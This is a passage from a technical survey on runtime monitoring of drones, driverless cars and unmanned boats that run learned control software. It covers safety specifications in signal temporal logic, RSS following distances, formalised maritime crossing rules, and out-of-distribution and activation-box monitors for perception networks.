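# Monitoring the behaviour of unmanned aerial, ground and surface vehicles that run learned navigation and control software

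## The vehicles, their learned software and what a monitor does

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that operate without a pilot, driver or helmsman at the controls. Some already work among the public in large numbers. The American company Zipline makes thousands of home deliveries a day by drone, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*. Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles.

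Engineers increasingly train the software that steers such vehicles instead of writing it rule by rule. They adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match recorded examples or it scores well in a simulator. A learned controller is software trained this way that turns sensor readings, or a description of the scene, into a plan, a trajectory or a steering command. Engineers cannot tell from its parameters what the vehicle will do in every situation, so operators add a monitor, a component that observes the vehicle during operation and reports unacceptable behaviour.

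### From sensor to actuator

A vehicle's navigation and control system is the chain of software between its sensors and its actuators (the motors, brakes, rudders and other parts that move the vehicle). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical chain for a car. A localisation layer combines sensor measurements with a stored map to fix the car's position. Perception software detects and classifies objects, marks out the drivable area and estimates where other road users are and how fast they are moving. Planning software then generates a trajectory (a path with times attached), and a control layer turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. A drone or a boat has much the same chain, but the hardware at the end is an autopilot, which sets motor speeds on a drone and throttle and rudder on a boat.

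Learning can enter at any link. Wing, a drone delivery company, uses it in perception: in Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?*, learned vision models sort the ground below into roads, trees and other categories so that the drone can pick a delivery spot. At the other end of the chain is low-level control, such as holding an aircraft's attitude. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, distinguish two designs there. They write the vehicle's motion as

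ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state (position, speed, attitude), u is the command, and f and g describe how the vehicle responds. In indirect control, a network estimates the unknown parts of f and g, and a conventional formula computes u from the estimates. In direct control the network produces the command itself. The difference matters to anyone building a monitor, because an indirect design leaves behind an estimate that one can compare with the measured motion, and a direct design may leave nothing except the command.

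A similar trade-off applies to the whole chain. A modular system keeps localisation, perception, planning and control as separate software with defined outputs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that this arrangement lets teams develop each module independently and is widespread in industry. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that each module has a clear objective and fails in relatively interpretable ways. However, they criticise the connections between modules, because engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and planning then works from delayed or simplified information.

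An end-to-end system avoids those joints by training the whole mapping, from observations to motion, for the final driving task. In the narrowest form, one network turns camera images into steering commands. Guan and colleagues point out that the term has since broadened considerably. Many systems now described as end-to-end still compute maps, object lists or occupancy grids on the way to a trajectory. They count as end-to-end because they are trained to compute all of these in ways that improve the plan. The label alone is therefore not enough to judge how much a monitor can observe. One also needs to know which intermediate results the system exposes and whether the plan depends on them.

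### One system each from road, air and water

The design of Waymo's cars falls between the two architectures. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's own account of its system, describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The parts exchange learned numerical representations, but the system also produces explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate onboard layer then verifies each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based, so it may need checking too.

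A learned network can now command a drone's motors directly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that beat three human world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. One network detects the race gates in the camera image. A filter combines those detections with inertial measurements and a model of the drone to estimate its state. A second, very small network (three layers of 64 neurons) turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second, with no conventional autopilot loop between the network and the motors. At top speed, the drone moves about 6 cm between commands.

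In Cui, Zeng and colleagues' *Sim2Sea* (2026), a learned policy only chooses the heading of a 17-ton unmanned vessel, picking one of eighteen options every second. A conventional feedback controller works out the throttle and rudder signals. The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation and then ran it in open water at 10 knots. They say it is the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of that size. The coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on the boat's chart, which made the trial less demanding, but the other vessels were real. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin ready to take over.

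### Why testing before use falls short

Part of the difficulty is the number of test hours needed to show that failures are rare. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite the commercial aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/λ. For one failure in a billion hours, that is three billion hours without a failure. A small drone may not need to meet an airliner's standard, but even a standard a thousand times looser would require three million hours. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reports that Amazon's MK30 delivery drone was tested for 1,070 flight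 hours. Even if no failures occurred in that time, the hours alone would only support a claim of no more than about one failure in 357 hours. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever engineers retrain the software.

Simulation supplies far more hours, but only of situations that somebody has modelled. For the racing drone, Bahnam and colleagues found that simulation predicted real lap times closely but crash rates less well, because the simulator did not reproduce the errors in vision-based position estimates that sometimes caused real crashes. This is a problem for safety assessors, who want to know the crash rate. Waymo, which has more road experience than almost anyone, says that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and uses simulation to look for rare events before its cars encounter them.

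Small errors also compound in learned controllers, a weakness that Guan and colleagues trace to early systems that imitated human drivers. An error takes the vehicle into a position that an expert driver would rarely be in, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover, and the next output is likely to be worse. A test that replays recorded drives will miss this because the vehicle in a replay never leaves the expert's path.

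Between 1999 and 2009, NASA and Boeing flew a modified F-15B with neural networks in its flight control system. Emami and colleagues recount that the networks improved pitch control when the aircraft had simulated or real structural damage, but that with faults in the control surfaces the results ranged from slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations. One concern raised by the programme was unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

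A sound check can also go out of date quickly when the surroundings change. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, carries the factual report on two MK30 drones that flew into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstructions at about 06:58 and found none. A construction crew put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday. The first drone struck the crane at 09:49, and the second hit it while the crane operator was still looking into the first strike. The report gives no cause, so it does not establish whether the drones' own sensors should have detected the crane.

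### Three kinds of behavioural deviation

A monitor needs a reference point to compare the vehicle with. Three are commonly used, and a departure from any of them is a behavioural deviation.

- **A written rule.** Engineers can often state a rule as a quantity that must not fall below zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart: the distance between them, minus 30, must never be negative. Speed limits and no-fly zones fit the same form.
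- **The training conditions.** The vehicle may meet fog, a road layout or a worn propeller that its training never covered. This is related to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, but a vehicle can be inside its stated domain and still meet something absent from its training data.
- **The expected motion.** A model predicts how the vehicle should move under the current command, and the monitor compares the prediction with the measurement. If a car commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² and achieves 3, something is wrong with the brakes, the road or the model.

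A vehicle can move as expected and still be heading for a collision. The Tolleson drone had a planned altitude of about 200 feet, and its last recorded position, some 150 feet from the crane, was at about that height on a steady easterly heading. Its altitude and heading were as expected, so a monitor that compared only expected and measured motion would probably have reported nothing until the impact.

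The racing drone, by contrast, finished its fastest lap even though the measured forces and motor speeds departed substantially from the nominal model. At times they exceeded the 30% margin of variation that Bahnam and colleagues used to evaluate the controller in simulation, so an alarm set at that margin would have gone off during a winning run. Deviation is therefore evidence of danger, but the strength of that evidence varies. A monitor that covers one reference point also leaves the other two unchecked.

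### Detecting, deciding and intervening

Detecting means producing a signal that the vehicle has deviated or is about to. A person or system must then decide whether to act on the signal, and how. Intervening means changing what reaches the actuators. People often use "monitor" for all three steps, which makes it hard to work out afterwards which one failed. For example, the decision logic can fail to act on an alarm, or a correct decision can switch control to a backup that is unable to handle the situation.

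The MK30 has separate components for some of these jobs. Chain Store Age describes a monitoring computer that tracks the primary flight control algorithm. If the computer detects an anomaly in flight, it can transfer control to a backup controller and trigger a return home. Hobbs and colleagues use the term runtime assurance for systems like this, which monitor an unverified controller and replace or alter its commands when needed for safety.

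On the boat in *Sim2Sea*, the protection acts earlier, before the policy chooses a heading. For each of the eighteen headings, the software calculates whether the boat would hit another vessel or an obstacle within a short horizon, and removes those that would lead to a collision. The learned policy then chooses from the rest. The operator backs up this check and does all three jobs in person, watching the instruments and camera feeds, judging the risk and switching to manual control. In the trials, when Cui and colleagues removed the component that gives the policy a memory of recent motion, the boat manoeuvred erratically and collided despite the check, because the check assumes simple straight-line motion and a heavy boat does not move like that.

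### How much time there is to react

Detection, decision and intervention all take time, and the vehicle keeps moving while they happen. Three hypothetical vehicles with illustrative figures show how much time there is: a delivery quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a driverless car and a survey boat. A vehicle travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance D, the time left for everything that must happen before braking begins is

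t = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

| Illustrative vehicle | Speed | Deceleration | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Reaction time, obstacle at 30 m | Reaction time, obstacle at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery quadrotor | 12 m/s | 4 m/s² | 3.0 s | 18 m | 1.0 s | 6.8 s |
| Driverless car | 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 18.75 m | 0.75 s | 5.4 s |
| Survey boat | 8 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 20 s | 80 m | none | 2.5 s |

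The boat has the least time to spare when an obstacle comes into view less than 150 metres away, and inside 80 metres it cannot stop in time. Beyond 150 metres, the car has the least. If an obstacle appears 30 metres from the car, a monitor that runs once a second, like the control loop on the *Sim2Sea* boat, could use up all the car's spare time waiting for its next cycle. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that milliseconds matter when an object emerges from behind a parked car.

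The boat needs to detect obstacles from farther away, and a faster computer would barely help. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the boat cannot stop in time however quickly the monitor responds, and would hit it at about 6.3 m/s. Every extra 100 metres of warning gives the boat 12.5 seconds, compared with 8.3 for the quadrotor and 6.7 for the car. The boat can also turn, which is how the *Sim2Sea* vessel avoids traffic while holding its speed, but turning takes room too. In one simulated experiment in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), a ferry under a learned controller reached its goal in 57.2% of runs and collided in the other 42.8%, mainly with obstacles that appeared close by or directly ahead. The ferry had only a rear thruster and could only move forward, so it had too little room to manoeuvre, and by then no monitor could have prevented a collision.

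The quadrotor has a comfortable margin only because it flies at a modest speed. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) gives the top speed of one of Wing's drones as 60 mph, or about 27 m/s. At that speed, with the same braking, the stopping distance would be 90 metres instead of 18, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. An approaching obstacle shortens the available time further. If another vessel approaches the survey boat head-on at 8 m/s and does not slow down, it covers 160 metres while the boat is stopping, so the boat has to start braking when the vessel is 240 metres away.

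## Specifying acceptable behaviour

A monitor can only check rules that refer to things the vehicle measures. Most of the work of specification is turning instructions like "Keep away from people" into rules like "Stay at least 5 metres inside this boundary", which a monitor can check if the drone has data on its own position and the boundary's.

### From hazards to rules

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis. They list the ways the vehicle could cause harm, work out what would have to happen first, and look for something in that chain of events that the vehicle can measure early enough to prevent the harm. For example, the delivery quadrotor could come down on people outside the area the operator has cleared. It would first have to cross the edge of that area, and it can measure its distance from the edge. If the position estimate can be wrong by 3 m and a gust can push the quadrotor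 2 m before the controller corrects, the engineers need a margin of 5 m, so the rule is that the quadrotor must always stay at least 5 m inside the edge.

Some drone operators in Europe have to do a similar exercise to get a flight permit. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes work with the German aircraft maker Volocopter. It explains that the required risk assessment defines a volume for normal flight and a contingency volume for manoeuvring when there is a problem. The assessment also requires a check during the flight that the drone is within these bounds.

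Hazards can also come from sensors. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and an attacker can fake the broadcasts. Baumeister and colleagues therefore wrote a rule, based on an aviation standard, that compares the broadcast positions with those from a second sensor.

Other hazards do not lead to a rule. If the quadrotor cannot detect thin overhead wires, a rule about its distance from them is useless, so the operator has to keep it away from places with wires.

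### The operational design domain

Such restrictions belong in the vehicle's written operational design domain (ODD). An ODD is useful to a monitor only if each condition has a limit that somebody can check, by sensor or before departure. The table gives a short ODD for each example vehicle, with illustrative limits.

| Condition | Delivery quadrotor | Driverless car | Survey boat |
|---|---|---|---|
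| Place | Fenced area, surveyed for wires and masts | Mapped city streets | Open water, away from fairways and shallows |
| Speed | Up to 12 m/s | Up to 15 m/s | Up to 8 m/s |
| Weather | Wind up to 8 m/s, no icing | Dry road, visibility at least 100 m | Waves up to 1 m, visibility at least 5 km |
| Traffic | No crewed aircraft within 2 km | Ordinary city traffic | At most one other vessel on a collision course |
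| Equipment | Position error below 3 m | Brakes able to deliver 6 m/s² | Radar working |

Several of these limits exist because a rule depends on them. The quadrotor's 5 m margin assumes a position error below 3 m. If the error grows to 6 m, the quadrotor's estimated position can satisfy the rule while the quadrotor is actually outside the fence.

Researchers sometimes define an ODD without using the term. *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2021) expresses part of the maritime collision regulations in logic, assuming deep enough water, no fairways or traffic marks, good visibility and only power-driven vessels. Anyone who uses these rules on a real boat has to include those assumptions in the boat's ODD and define "good visibility" in metres.

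The domain can also matter for certification. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) case study by Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, describes regulators' plans to certify an unmanned aircraft together with the specific operation it will perform, because limits on altitude, speed and location can change the risk considerably. Using sensors to check whether the vehicle is still inside its domain is a separate problem, and is harder for conditions such as fog than for speed.

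### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Many rules involve time as well as a limit. A drone must stay inside its fence for the whole flight, and a boat may have two minutes in which to make a turn. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules like these. A formula starts from a measured quantity that should not fall below zero and adds operators for time, chiefly G ("always") and F ("eventually"), each with an optional interval. If d is the distance to the fence in metres, the quadrotor's rule is

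G(d − 5 ≥ 0)

An STL formula also has a robustness score, which gives the room the vehicle has left before it breaks the rule, or the amount by which it has broken it. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, trace the logic to Maler and Nickovic in 2004 and the score to Fainekos and Pappas in 2009. The score follows from a few definitions:

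| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | The value of h |
| not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| G over an interval, A | The lowest score of A in the interval |
| F over an interval, A | The highest score of A in the interval |

Suppose the quadrotor measures distances of 9, 7 and 6.5 m from the fence. Subtracting the 5 m minimum gives 4, 2 and 1.5 m, and "always" takes the lowest, so the robustness is 1.5 m. If the next reading is 4.6 m, the robustness drops to −0.4 m. It cannot rise again during the flight, even if the drone flies straight back, because "always" takes the lowest value of the whole flight. A monitor that runs during the flight therefore needs to calculate robustness over a recent window, or use a further rule about recovery, such as "whenever d is below 5, it must be at least 5 again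 within 3 seconds".

A positive score does not mean that the drone can still avoid breaking the rule. At 12 m/s the quadrotor needs 18 m to stop. At 6.5 m from the fence it has 1.5 m to spare, and with braking of 4 m/s² it can only stop in that distance if it is approaching at less than about 3.5 m/s. A better rule subtracts the stopping distance as well:

G(d − 5 − v²/(2a) ≥ 0)

where v is the speed towards the fence and a is the braking deceleration. At 6.5 m and 12 m/s the score is now −16.5 m instead of +1.5 m. Even this version leaves out the time the system takes to react. Baumeister and colleagues dealt with the same problem by having the monitor estimate the time until the drone breaches the fence, which in this case would be about half a second.

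Scores are harder to interpret when a specification mixes units. If a rule combines distance and heading, the lower of "3 metres" and "10 degrees" has no meaning until somebody decides how many degrees are equivalent to one metre. Pedersen and colleagues make scores comparable by rescaling them all to between −1 and 1, but a score of 0.4 then depends on the scaling as well as on the vessel's behaviour.

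### Following distance for the car

The gap a car needs depends on its own speed and the speed of the car in front, so a fixed gap is a poor rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that expresses the legal duty of reasonable care in numbers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules for which collision avoidance can be proved as a mathematical theorem.

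For two cars in one lane, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car needs a gap of at least

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can reliably achieve, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

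In this example, both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s reaction time, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 m at its original speed while reacting, plus 0.25 m from accelerating, and then needs 256/12 = 21.33 m to stop from 16 m/s. The front car stops in 225/16 = 14.06 m. The required gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 14.06, or about 15 m, so a car 20 m behind has a robustness of about 5 m.

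The formula also shows why the car's ODD is limited to dry roads. If rain reduces the car's own braking to 4 m/s² and nothing else changes, the required gap grows to nearly 26 m. The designers could add wet roads to the ODD, but only if the monitor switches to the lower braking value when it rains.

RSS regulates how the rear car responds to a short gap, rather than requiring the gap to be at least d_min at all times, because another driver can pull into the space ahead and shorten the gap without the rear car doing anything wrong. In the single-lane version, once the gap becomes too short, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the reaction time and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A monitor can check this rule directly and use it to distinguish a car that another driver has put in danger from one that is responding badly.

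Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds in this way will never rear-end the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than B. The proof does not establish whether B is right. It also assumes the measured gap and speeds are correct, so a perception error of 5 m uses up a third of the 15 m gap.

### A crossing rule for the boat

Rules for behaviour at sea already exist, but they were written for people. Under the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), when two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses and risk colliding, the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed.

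To put the crossing rule into logic, Krasowski and Althoff first define when a crossing exists. Three conditions must hold together:

- The two vessels would collide within 420 seconds if both held their course and speed.
- The other vessel lies between 5° and 112.5° to starboard of the bow.
- The other vessel is heading towards the boat's left side.

The crossing must also persist for 60 seconds before the duty to give way applies, so a brief fluctuation in the measured heading will not trigger it. In the version that Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, published three years later, the rule reads, with their parameter values filled in:

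G(persistent crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s](starboard turn of at least 20°) and F[60 s, 200 s](no collision possible))

Whenever a persistent crossing begins, the boat must make a clear turn to starboard within 130 seconds, and at some point between 60 and 200 seconds the two vessels must no longer be on a collision course. The 2021 version required only that the crossing end, so a boat could satisfy it by turning until the other vessel was no longer on its starboard side, while still heading for that vessel.

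The original formulas use conditions that are either true or false. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) restates them in STL, which also gives each rule a robustness score.

If the survey boat and a crossing vessel both travel at 8 m/s at right angles, they close at about 11.3 m/s, so with a 420-second horizon the rule applies from about 4.75 km. The 5 km visibility limit in the boat's ODD is based on this distance. Krasowski and Althoff admit that their horizon may be too conservative near the shore. Their 2024 simulations used a container ship 175 m long, and the builder of a small survey boat that can stop in 80 m would probably choose a shorter horizon.

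Krasowski and Althoff checked the 2021 rules against recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels off the US coast, and on average 98% of the vessels obeyed all of them. This suggests that ordinary traffic rarely breaks the rules, but it is weak evidence that a good navigator would turn 20° within two minutes. A rule of the form "if there is a crossing, then turn" counts as satisfied whenever there is no crossing, and ships on the open sea can usually keep well apart.

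### Words that resist formalisation

Pedersen and colleagues list "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" among the COLREG terms without numerical definitions. Engineers can choose a number for each, but it may not restrict the vessel at all. In Krasowski and Althoff's 2021 rules, any speed from zero up to the vessel's maximum counts as safe. Pedersen and colleagues lower the limit according to visibility, traffic and distance from the shore. This is closer to the rule's purpose, but someone still has to choose how to weight each factor.

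"Good seamanship" is even harder to specify. A German shipping-traffic ordinance, in the translation published by Deutsche Flagge, requires everyone taking part in shipping traffic to observe the precautions that good seamanship or special circumstances demand. This phrase covers situations that the other rules did not anticipate, so a fixed list of conditions would defeat its purpose. The same difficulty arises in an emergency. Krasowski and Althoff say that the COLREGs do not specify what it means to minimise the risk of collision when the other vessel fails to act. They wrote an emergency controller based on their own interpretation and say they cannot verify that it minimises risk.

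Formalisation can also introduce mistakes. Krasowski and Althoff gave the stand-on duty the lowest priority, so a vessel starts to give way if the other vessel changes course and alters the geometry of the encounter. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13(d), under which an overtaking vessel still counts as overtaking until it is past and clear, even if the bearing between the two vessels changes.

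With three vessels, the regulations can conflict, because one vessel may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a recent study of real-time monitoring at sea, still treats each encounter as involving only two vessels. Pedersen and colleagues simulated such a conflict, with one ship approaching head-on and another crossing from the side. When their own ship only turned to starboard, it passed too close to the crossing ship and broke several rules. When it first steered a full circle and then turned to starboard, every score was positive. The score for Rule 17, which tells a stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed, was a perfect 1.00. The ship may have begun its circle only when the crossing ship was close enough for Rule 17 to permit a manoeuvre, or the formula may have treated a full circle as no change of course. It would be worth asking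 experienced navigators whether they would accept the manoeuvre before relying on the score.

### What the DLR and Volocopter teams learned

DLR and Saarland University spent about a year writing monitoring rules for DLR's ARTIS research aircraft. Adolf and colleagues interviewed the engineers responsible for each component, wrote the rules with them, and then tested the rules on logs of known flights. Most of the rules concern the health of the navigation and control system, and would be just as useful with a learned controller as with a conventional one.

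One rule checks for jumps in the position reported by satellite navigation. It multiplies the measured speed by the time since the last reading and raises an alarm if the position has moved more than 1 m further than that. At 12 m/s and 50 readings a second, a drone moves 0.24 m between readings, so a step of more than 1.24 m would trigger the alarm. A slow drift would not, so the rule detects only some false positions. Other rules check how often signals arrive, whether the mission software changes state in a permitted order, and whether a landing is complete within 20 seconds. Without the deadline, the landing rule would require only that the aircraft eventually land, and no monitor could ever declare it broken.

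Adolf and colleagues called writing such specifications "extremely difficult and expensive" but judged it worthwhile, partly because the rules made debugging faster and partly because they documented what each component required from the others. The monitors had little effect on the flight software's timing, although the team measured this on a test rig and not in flight.

Over three years, the Volocopter team wrote rules for flight phases, battery and sensor checks, the geofence, and the remote-control system, which had to switch to a secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing its connection to the main one. Each monitor had to work on recorded logs, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's own hardware and finally in flight, and the data arrived in a different format at each stage. If engineers edit a rule to fit each new format, the earlier tests no longer apply to it. Baumeister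 and colleagues therefore froze each specification after the log analysis and handled format changes in a separate conversion layer. They regard this as their main finding, and it seems sound advice for anyone whose vehicle is still under development.

Acceptable behaviour depends on the phase of flight. A minimum altitude, for example, makes sense in cruise but not during landing. *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations* (2020), a Virginia Tech thesis, therefore activates different sets of monitors in different phases of a simulated flight. To identify the phase, a monitor calculates how often each condition held during the past second, because the sensors report at different rates and comparing their latest values could mix old readings with new.

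Only some of Volocopter's monitors were flight-tested. In the test flight on its VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kg, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station and did not intervene. The project is good evidence that engineers can write such rules and run them on a real aircraft, but it did not test whether acting on them automatically makes flying safer.

### Unforeseen hazards and overcautious rules

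Adolf and colleagues largely agree with the common objection that rules only cover the hazards somebody thought of. In their experience, systems often fail in flight because an unforeseen event invalidates the assumptions behind the requirements, not because a programmer made an error. They propose monitoring those assumptions too. For example, an engineer who cannot list everything that might corrupt the position estimate can still write a rule that the estimated error must stay below 3 m.

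This helps, but only with assumptions that somebody has noticed. When the first Amazon drone hit the crane in Tolleson, the crew was relying on a scan of the area that was nearly three hours old. A rule against flying on a scan more than an hour old would have grounded both drones, but there is no guarantee that anyone would have written it before the accident. The main reason for also comparing the vehicle with its training conditions and its expected motion is that neither comparison requires anyone to have identified the hazard in advance.

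People also object that strict rules forbid reasonable behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. It cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, and it could obey a rule against ever being in that position only by staying parked. They therefore require only that the car should not cause an accident and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

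The amount of caution required depends on the assumed braking and reaction values. With those used above, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of about 39 m. If the rear car must assume that the front car could stop instantly, the gap becomes about 95 m, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set these values, because setting them means deciding what road users may expect of one another. That seems right, because a manufacturer choosing its own value of B has a commercial reason to choose a low one.

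Some rules conflict whatever numbers they use. A car may need to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and a specification that treats all rules equally will either stop the car or raise an alarm at a sensible manoeuvre. The usual solution is to rank the rules, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over keeping to the lane. The dispute over Rule 13(d) shows that the ranking needs as much scrutiny as the rules. The practical check is to run the whole specification over recordings of competent driving, flying or navigation and examine every alarm it raises.

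## Checking whether the software can handle its inputs

If the driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor that checks its distance from pedestrians raises no alarm, because it has no pedestrian's position to measure from. Engineers therefore also check whether the perception software is likely to interpret the latest image or laser scan correctly.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these checks by what they examine:

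- ODD monitors compare the vehicle's situation with the conditions in its operational design domain, usually with data from other sensors.
- OOD monitors compare the input with the training data and flag out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike anything the network learned from.
- OMS monitors look at the network's internal values or its output for signs that this particular network is giving a wrong answer. An input that it gets wrong is out-of-model-scope.

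ODD and OOD monitors can reject an image before the network processes it, whereas an OMS monitor can only act after the network has at least partly processed the image. Researchers use the labels loosely, and many methods published as OOD detection read a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify those methods as OMS monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

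### Range checks on position and attitude

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built an operational design domain (ODD) monitor for a DLR drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad. The team trusted the network only between 20 and 50 m above the ground, at up to 10 m/s, with the camera tilted by no more than 10°. Height, speed and tilt all affect the image. A person seen from 100 m is half as many pixels across as from 50 m, speed blurs the picture, and tilt changes the apparent shape of a body.

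The aircraft had wider limits of 100 m, 15 m/s and 45°. At 80 m, the drone is therefore within its limits, but its person detector is outside its own domain. A monitor that used the aircraft's limits would miss the problem.

The check starts with position, velocity and attitude from the flight controller. Satellite navigation altitude is measured from a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the software subtracts the terrain height on a stored map to get the height above the ground. It then compares each value with its range and checks the position against a geofence. A safety switch treats the detections as trustworthy only if every value is in range and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor has raised no alarm.

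Such rules are simple enough to verify and certify, although conditions such as fog remain hard to measure.

### Image properties and training quantiles

Torens and colleagues' OOD monitor reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

| Property | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value of the pixels, divided by 255 |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i |
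| Edges | Share of pixels where a filter for abrupt brightness changes gives at least 25 |

Entropy is an imperfect substitute for contrast. An image with half its pixels black and half white has the maximum possible contrast but an entropy score of only 0.125.

The engineers calculate the four numbers for every training image and fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to each property. They mark off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%, where the network has seen too few examples. During operation, the monitor calculates these numbers for each new image. In the simplest version, which Dario and colleagues also use, it rejects the image if any of the four numbers falls outside its range. False alarms add up across the properties. If each range left out 1% of the training images at each end, and the properties varied independently, about 8% of familiar images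 would fail at least one check.

Checking each property against its own range also misses unusual combinations. If the dark training images all had dull colours, a dark, vivid image would be new to the network even though its brightness and saturation had each appeared in training. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the training average, accounting for how the properties vary together.

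Checks on properties such as overall brightness and the number of edges don't cover what the image shows. A lorry parked on a runway barely changes either. To detect unfamiliar content, researchers use learned methods such as autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training images.

### Boxes around a network's internal values

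A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) assume that inputs of the same class produce similar numbers in the layers near the output. Their monitor records the range of those numbers in training and rejects a prediction if the new numbers fall outside it.

They illustrate the method with two watched neurons and two classes, here called A and B. The training inputs of class A produce the pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The smallest box around them runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The box for class B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39.

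Suppose the network assigns a new input to class A. The monitor checks the input's pair of values against only the box for A. It accepts the pair (0.45, 0.50) and rejects (0.20, 0.40), which lies in neither box. It also rejects (0.02, 0.30), because that pair is typical of class B and so contradicts the prediction.

If a class forms two separate groups of points, a single box also covers the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the points first and draw a box around each group. They add groups until another one brings little improvement. The run-time check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron for each box. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms.

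A wrong answer still passes if its values fall inside a box for the predicted class. Dario and colleagues apply the method to object detectors by checking the values behind each object that the network reports, so it cannot catch an object that the network misses completely.

### Confidence, ensembles and consistency

The simplest OMS monitor uses the network's own confidence score and rejects any answer below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but a network can give a wrong answer a high score, and an object it misses gets no score.

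Ensemble methods run several networks on the same input and treat disagreement between their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that needs fewer resources, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Both methods multiply the computing work, and engineers have to calibrate how much disagreement triggers an alarm.

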